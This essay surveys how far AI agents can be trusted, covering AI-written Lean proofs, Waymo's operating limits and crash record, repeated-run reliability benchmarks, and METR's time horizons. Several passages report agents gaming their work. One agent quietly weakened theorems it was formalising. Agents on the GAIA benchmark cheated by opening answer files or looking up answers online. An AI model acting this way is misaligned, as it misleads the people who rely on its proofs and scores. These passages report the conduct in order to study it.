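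In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* gives OpenAI's figures of roughly 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and check it. Earlier that month, Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and mathematicians used Breitner's con-leche to check it.

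Agents still produce much of their mathematics without a formal proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, of which 290 had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that checking helped, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in five. For about 38 of the 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

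### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but whether the statement means what people think it means is a separate matter. A prime is a number above 1 that is divisible *only* by 1 and itself. Suppose an agent writes the definition without "only":

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  p > 1 ∧ 1 ∣ p ∧ p ∣ p
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides". Every number above 1 now counts as prime, including 8 and 10. An agent can therefore prove in a line or two that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, which is one of the oldest problems in number theory. The kernel will rightly accept the proof, but the proof is worthless because it isn't about actual primes.

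Buzzard gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It lets a, b and c be any members of ℕ, Lean's name for the natural numbers, which include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An agent could disprove this version in one line without showing anything about Fermat's theorem.

Someone who knows Lean would spot either mistake quickly, because the statements are short. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to trust because its conclusion mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, however strange the definitions inside its 13 million lines. A tool called Comparator checked that this conclusion matched one fixed in advance. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies one file with the statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms.

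The classification of finite simple groups is harder to trust, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that they are right. If the definition of the largest sporadic group, the Monster, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, and no valid proof could show the list to be complete. But the proof is not evidence against definitions loose enough to let in extra groups, because they would make "every finite simple group is on the list" easier to prove.

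Agents can also change a statement while they work. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a researcher at the University of Washington describes an agent that was formalising theorems from his paper. While checking its work, he noticed that it had weakened some of them by adding conditions. When he objected, it began proving that the new conditions followed from the original ones. Comparing the theorems with a fixed reference file would have caught the change automatically.

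A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. A valid Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to borrow a technique from the written proof still has to check that proof.

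### Credit and understanding

A proof can be correct and still misrepresent where its ideas came from. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on, a problem that only people who knew that work could have noticed.

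A valid proof also doesn't mean that anyone understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require every 2027 submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers. Even with this limit, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual number.

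Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has checked but considers this belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that he doesn't *know* such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians don't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true either, since few have worked through Wiles's proof and the rest rely on those who have.

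The larger difference is that a reader can learn something from Wiles's proof. Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the published version of their proof, and about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files duplicate a statement in another file word for word. Many of the major theorems are restricted to what the argument needed. When Anthropic tried a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

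Agents can also write formal mathematics for others to build on. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a library based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, with every entry linked to the original text. People and agents can use its definitions and theorems in new proofs.

### From proofs to programs

The same method can show that software works. An engineer states precisely what a program should do in a *specification*, an agent proves that the program meets it, and a kernel checks the proof. The specification can be wrong in the same way as the definition of a prime. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input excludes that program, but still allows one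 that takes a year to finish.

Cryptography suits this method because mathematicians have already defined what much of its software should compute. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code from real products into Lean. AI provers then proved that the code matched definitions in existing libraries. Without those libraries, someone would first have had to write the definitions and check them.

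Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, also have a natural specification: the translated program must do what the original did. Claude Code wrote the code and proofs for one compiler, Axon, but its developers still test and audit it. Levine (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, circulated the abstract of their paper and called the idea that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary "a wee bit aggressive".

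Most software has no precise statement of what it should do. Before anyone could prove that a travel-booking program is correct, somebody would have to decide what it should do when a flight sells out halfway through a purchase, when two discounts conflict or when a passenger's name doesn't fit the airline's form. An agent could draft those rules, but a person would have to judge whether they were right. That effort makes sense for an encryption routine that runs on millions of machines, but for a script that one department uses twice, checking the output takes less work.

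## Driverless taxis as planners trusted within limits

No program can prove in advance that a left turn across traffic will go well, because nobody can write down everything the other drivers might do. The case for trusting driverless taxis rests instead on their measured record within fixed limits. Waymo's cars make such turns all day without anyone reviewing them first. A passenger enters a destination, and the car, like any other planning agent, chooses its actions and adjusts them as conditions change. It picks a route, changes lanes and brakes in response to what its sensors detect. The passenger doesn't have to check these decisions and can sleep on the way. According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), Waymo provides over half a million trips a week on surface streets.

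### How the limits work

Engineers call the conditions that a driverless car is built for its *operational design domain*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo the state's first permit to test without a safety driver in 2018. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits up to 65 mph within an area marked on a map, by day or night, in fog and light rain. The DMV extended the permitted area in November 2025 to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo decides how much of the permitted area to serve.

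Limits can also change at short notice. Rules that California approved in April 2026 let emergency officials order a company to move its cars out of an area, or keep them away, within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Waymo narrows the limits itself when it finds a fault. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

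A car can still encounter something it can't handle inside its permitted area. Some automated cars then hand control to a person in the driver's seat. Waymo's cars have nobody there, so under the industry's standard classification they must reach a "minimal risk condition" by themselves, which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. If a car's software is only uncertain, the car can contact Waymo's remote staff. Waymo says they give the car more information about its surroundings in difficult or uncommon situations. This is a kind of human review, but it happens only when the car requests it.

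That arrangement works only if the car detects that something is wrong. The limit on area is easy to enforce because a program can compare the car's position with the edge of a map. A rule against entering construction zones is much harder to enforce because the car has to identify the zone from cones and signs. If it doesn't, nothing prompts it to stop or call for help.

### The record against human drivers

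By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. They had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

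These counts include crashes that were not the car's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a case where fault was unclear, in which a teenager got out of a moving Waymo and the car braked hard but ran over his foot. The reduction was largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes when 404 were expected. It was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 when 169 were expected, probably because a careful driver can do little about a car approaching from behind.

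Waymo calculated the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human count to include them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by place. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

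The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Beating that average is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features than the average car on the road.

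Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of scaling up the human count. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes worth reporting, the reduction was 68%.

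That agreement is good evidence that the benefit is real, though its size is less certain. The 68% rests on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement about which ones to count. For example, they excluded cases where someone complained of pain but then left the scene. The results also varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

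IIHS also concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Some transport researchers remain unconvinced that self-driving cars as a group crash less than people do, and it is hard to show that they're wrong without the other companies' mileage.

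### Twice off the freeway

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025 and has since had to stop them twice.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first stop. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in six incidents. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down for possible ones. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that still entered one, and began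 returning to freeways on 25 June.

Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, the highway patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared debris. Potter (2026), in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitating, and rejoining the queue after officers closed the gap. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other cities but kept driving on city streets.

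Two recalls followed on 19 November, each apparently covering the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall concerned hand signals from police and emergency workers. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

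City driving has a similar unresolved problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA is investigating whether the software update worked, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was installed.

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a comparison of crash rates would not have revealed the problem. The DMV acted on near misses, which seems right when the people at risk are road workers on foot. The incidents also show a disadvantage of running the same software in every car. When a person misreads a row of cones, the mistake involves only one car, but seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on the same day.

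### How much experience counts as proof

Suppose a system fails with probability f on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. That chance drops to 5% when fn equals ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n clean trials, an observer can therefore be 95% confident that

failure rate < 3 / n.

Showing that a system succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700.

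Kalra and Paddock applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. Americans died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

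Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the comparison with human drivers is still uncertain. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and RAND's rate covers the whole country, including freeways, not just Waymo's cities. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it counts them together with crashes that cause serious injuries. Human drivers have about 0.21 of these crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, which is often enough that 14 million miles without one would have shown an improvement.

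The test miles that regulators require before deployment are much weaker evidence. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the same rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Companies therefore need other evidence before deployment. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Companies can simulate any number of rare situations, but only those that somebody thought to include.

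The rule also depends on counting the right trials. A million miles of open freeway provide almost no evidence about construction zones, where the relevant trial is an encounter with a closure. Trials also aren't independent when every car shares the same flaw, so 1,000 cars passing the same well-marked closure in a night provide much less evidence than 1,000 different closures would. Strictly, the count should also restart with each software release. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, since dividing them would leave too few for a firm comparison, and relies on separate tests to approve each new release.

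### What software agents can borrow

A company that wants an agent to pay expense claims without review could set narrow limits in the same way. The agent might pay claims under $200 from current employees, in one currency, with a legible receipt, and send everything else to a person. These limits should be easier to enforce than Waymo's, because ordinary software can check the amount and look up the name on the payroll before payment. A limit such as "nothing unusual" would be harder to enforce, because the agent would have to recognise an unusual claim itself, as a driverless taxi has to recognise a construction zone.

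Stopping safely can also be easier in an office than on a road, because a claim left unpaid overnight does little harm, while a car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard. But an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two systems may leave both wrong, so its designers have to make sure it can finish or undo what it started.

The company would also need a human baseline. It could give the same sample of claims to the agent and to experienced clerks, have someone else find the errors without knowing who made them, and compare the error rates. Few offices know how often their own staff make mistakes, so they may demand perfection from an agent even if the people it replaces were wrong 2% of the time. The comparison would also have to weigh errors by their cost.

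Other parts of Waymo's case don't transfer as well to office agents. Office work can change overnight, as when a supplier switches its invoice format, while the physics of braking stays the same. An office agent may also do many kinds of work, and success at drafting contracts is little evidence that it can forecast sales, whereas a driverless taxi repeats one task. Finally, a bad assumption in a sales forecast may leave no trace, unlike an injury crash, which usually leaves police reports and insurance claims.

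Testing for a 99.9% success rate requires 3,000 trials. Waymo's fleet completes that many trips in about an hour, while a finance department that closes its books once a month would need 250 years to close them 3,000 times.

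## How consistently agents repeat their successes

A tester can check an agent's consistency by repeatedly resetting a copy of a finance department's software to the same starting point and having the agent close the books each time. Most benchmarks run each task only once and report the share the agent completed, so they don't measure whether it would complete the same tasks again.

### Two agents with the same score

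Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the others, while agent B has an 80% chance on every task. Both score about 80% on an ordinary benchmark. If a tester runs each task eight times, A succeeds every time on 80% of tasks, but B does so on only about 17% (0.8⁸).

This stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline and shop customers. *WRIT* (2026) gives the formula. If an agent succeeded in cᵢ of n runs of task i, then

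pass^k = average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the task counts as 15/28 towards pass^2. A more lenient measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With three attempts, it is 80% for A and 99.2% for B.

Agent A solves the same four-fifths of tasks every time and always fails the rest. Someone who knows which tasks A can do can use those results without checking them and do the other tasks herself. Agent B has a one-in-five chance of failing any task, so she would have to check all its results. If she has a sound checker, B is the better choice because it can retry each task until it succeeds, while retrying doesn't help A. B needs 1.25 attempts per task on average.

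Finding out which tasks A can do takes a lot of testing. B would pass eight runs in a row on 17% of tasks by luck, and a user who then trusted it on those tasks would still get a wrong result one time in five. Even after 20 runs of a task without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 15%, by the 3/n rule. New tasks are also rarely identical to old ones, so the user has to judge whether a new task is of a kind A can do before seeing the result.

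B can also be improved without a checker. If its errors are independent and its answers can be compared, a majority vote of five attempts is right 94% of the time. Further training could also help. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently, which training could make more likely. But pass@k doesn't predict how well the model will do after that training. Even with a checker, retrying works only if the agent can practise on a copy or undo what it did. A second attempt at a refund, for example, starts after the first has already paid out money.

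### Repeated runs of current models

Real agents fall between A and B. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving a bank employee access to an application. A simulated user supplied some details only when the agent asked. Programs checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the database and no others.

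| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is much more like agent A. If Claude Opus 5 had been like agent B, with the same chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of tasks in all 20 runs, so luck can't explain the 241 tasks it completed every time. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of tasks at least once, so retries could help it a lot. But across the models, many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database, so a user without the checking programs would often not know when to retry.

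The strongest models also repeated their successes consistently in APIFlow-Bench, the test of requests to business software. Wan and colleagues found that these models' success rates fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when a task counted as a success only if the model completed it in all five runs, while weaker models' rates fell by up to 26 points. Results vary by benchmark, though. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

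Some failures recur on every attempt, as agent A's do. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got any task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred across attempts. Retrying helps little with errors like these, but engineers can find and fix them. In a study described in Zhang's *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), the errors of 14 systems clustered on the same 141 situations. The models had usually interpreted the situation correctly but chosen the wrong action. When the facts determined the right action, having ordinary code choose it based on the model's interpretation raised accuracy to between 96% and 100%.

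### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The Princeton team tested 14 models for a February preprint and 15 for the conference version, in over 500 runs on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The team had expected reliability to improve slowly, so they fixed the list of measures before running the experiments. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists current scores for the 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks.

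*Consistency* means getting the same outcome on the same task. An airline's agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two is inconsistent, whichever answer is right. If p is the share of runs that succeed,

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)².

A task scores 0.04 if the agent succeeds in three of five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. The measure tends to overstate consistency because five runs can agree by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20.

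The 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. The preprint gave scores of 30% to 75%, but several readers pointed out that its formula wrongly gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree. Those scores are therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is still useful to know. The agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. The order matters if an agent sometimes charges a card before checking that the item is in stock, because an interruption between the two steps would leave the customer paying for nothing.

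*Robustness* means coping with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request or a service that fails for a moment. For rewording,

prompt robustness = success rate on reworded requests / success rate on the originals,

with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o rewrote the requests the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and fragments. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes to wording alone.

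Failed services seemed to matter less, with 11 of the 15 agents scoring at least 0.97, but that test was mild. It triggered a fault on 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries those calls itself up to three times, so only about 2% of all calls would return an error to the agent.

*Predictability* means that an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. *Calibration* is how well that confidence matches the agent's actual success. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by confidence, and

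calibration = 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate,

weighted by the number of tasks in each group. If an agent claims 90% confidence on half its tasks but gets 55% of them right, and claims 60% on the other half and gets 60% right, the average gap is 0.175 and the score is 0.825.

Calibration has improved a good deal in recent models, but users can't tell from good calibration which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks could say "80%" every time and be perfectly calibrated. A second measure, discrimination, is how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure, across all pairs of the two. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate of them, with a success rate of 80.0%, scores 0.54. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that were even modestly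 useful for picking out the correct results. For now, users can't rely on an agent's confidence to identify the tasks it can do alone.

*Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, concerns how much harm the failures do. One file-management agent might fail by misnaming folders and another by permanently deleting documents, even if both succeed 80% of the time. The measure is

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations.

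GPT-4o checked the records for violations, such as refunding more than a customer had paid, and rated each one's severity. Rabanser and colleagues converted the ratings to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.55, scores 0.98. An agent can get such a high score even if one violation was disastrous, so the researchers report safety separately. Newer models break fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

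### How far reliability has lagged

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Over the 18 months of releases in the preprint, accuracy (the average success rate) rose steadily on both benchmarks. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a straight-line extension of the trend would still bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this because they think each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, will be hard to achieve.

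The conference version extends the period to 24 months and adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a success rate of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The tracker lists no newer models, so Li and colleagues' results are a better guide to Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-6 models.

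The least reliable agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has a reliability score of 0.69. The most reliable succeeds 74.6% of the time and scores 0.87. These scores exaggerate how far reliability lags behind success rate, because even an agent that fails five times out of six gets 0.69. The better agent fails 70% less often, and the gap between its reliability score and a perfect 1 is 58% smaller.

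About three quarters of that difference in reliability comes from predictability, which depends on accuracy. The overall score measures predictability as one minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that always claims to be certain of success gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so it can raise that score just by succeeding more often. Consistency differs much less between the two agents (0.72 and 0.82). The evidence of a lag is therefore stronger for consistency than for the overall score.

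The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA by opening a file that contained the answer or by finding answers on websites that host the benchmark. The conference version closes these loopholes, but some of the accuracy reported in the preprint may have come from looking up answers.

### Whether accuracy will be enough

Sufficiently accurate agents have to be consistent. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value it would have if every task were equally likely to succeed. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36, as for agent B, to 1, as for agent A. At 95% accuracy it is at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96. Likewise, an agent that is right 99% of the time must complete at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of tasks eight times in a row.

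The tracker already shows some of this effect, as the four agents that succeed more than 74% of the time also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. But the link is weaker at lower accuracy. The agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time scores 0.80 because it mostly fails the same tasks each time, while one that succeeds 50.3% of the time scores 0.55. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

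Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but they reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tests and will stay that way because researchers keep writing harder ones. Agents are far from perfect on these two benchmarks, where the best average is 80%. The prediction that they will stay that way is less convincing for a company with a limited domain, since its expense claims don't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. An agent could fail 40% of a new test and still process those expense claims correctly 99.9% of the time.

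Even a 99.9% success rate on one set of requests doesn't show that the agent can handle the same requests in other words, or that its errors on the remaining 0.1% are harmless, so the company would need to test both separately.

### What the two benchmarks leave out

The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. With so few tasks, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Neither benchmark covers medicine, law or work that takes days, and nobody in the tests tried to trick the agent. The team also ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software. They turned off random variation in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

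An outside review on PREreview objects to the preprint's equal weighting of every dimension, because a bank cares more about broken rules than about variable running costs. It also questions the use of an AI judge for harm and suggests that related measures may count the same quality twice, as predictability and accuracy partly do. Rabanser and colleagues agree that users should choose their own weights and list the AI judge as a limitation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rejects a combined score and recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the tests begin. This seems better for anyone deciding whether to stop checking an agent's results, because high consistency can't make up for a costly violation.

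The review's other main criticism is that agents rate their own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues answer that customers of the leading models can't see the internal signals that other methods need, and that using a second model as a judge would add delay and cost. Those are good reasons to measure self-reported confidence, though a company with enough at stake could pay for the second model.

Repeated runs also can't reveal an error that an agent makes every time. In Zhang's example, a search finds 343 accounts but returns only the first page of 100. An agent that reported "100 accounts" on every run would score perfectly on consistency. If the database never reported the total, better planning wouldn't prevent the mistake, and the database's designers would have to include the total in the results.

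## How long a task agents can finish at a given success rate

Repeated runs show whether an agent can do the same task again, but not whether it could finish a longer one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task models can finish. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate. METR reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, both far below what most people would accept for work that nobody checks.

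### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no reliable time. Each model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Programs grade every run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.

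METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% success, the bracketed term is 1/4. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those figures imply a β of about 0.81.

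A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

A 50% success rate can also mislead, because it may average tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the variation in GPT-5's results at this length therefore came from differences between tasks.

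### The trend and its margin of error

METR's first set of tasks showed the 50% horizon doubling about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster growth in recent years, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered those of two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, making the growth trend steeper.

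Horizons soon became too long for METR's tasks to measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In a separate analysis of its methods, METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. That drop may be due to chance, since a few tasks can move the result this much, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

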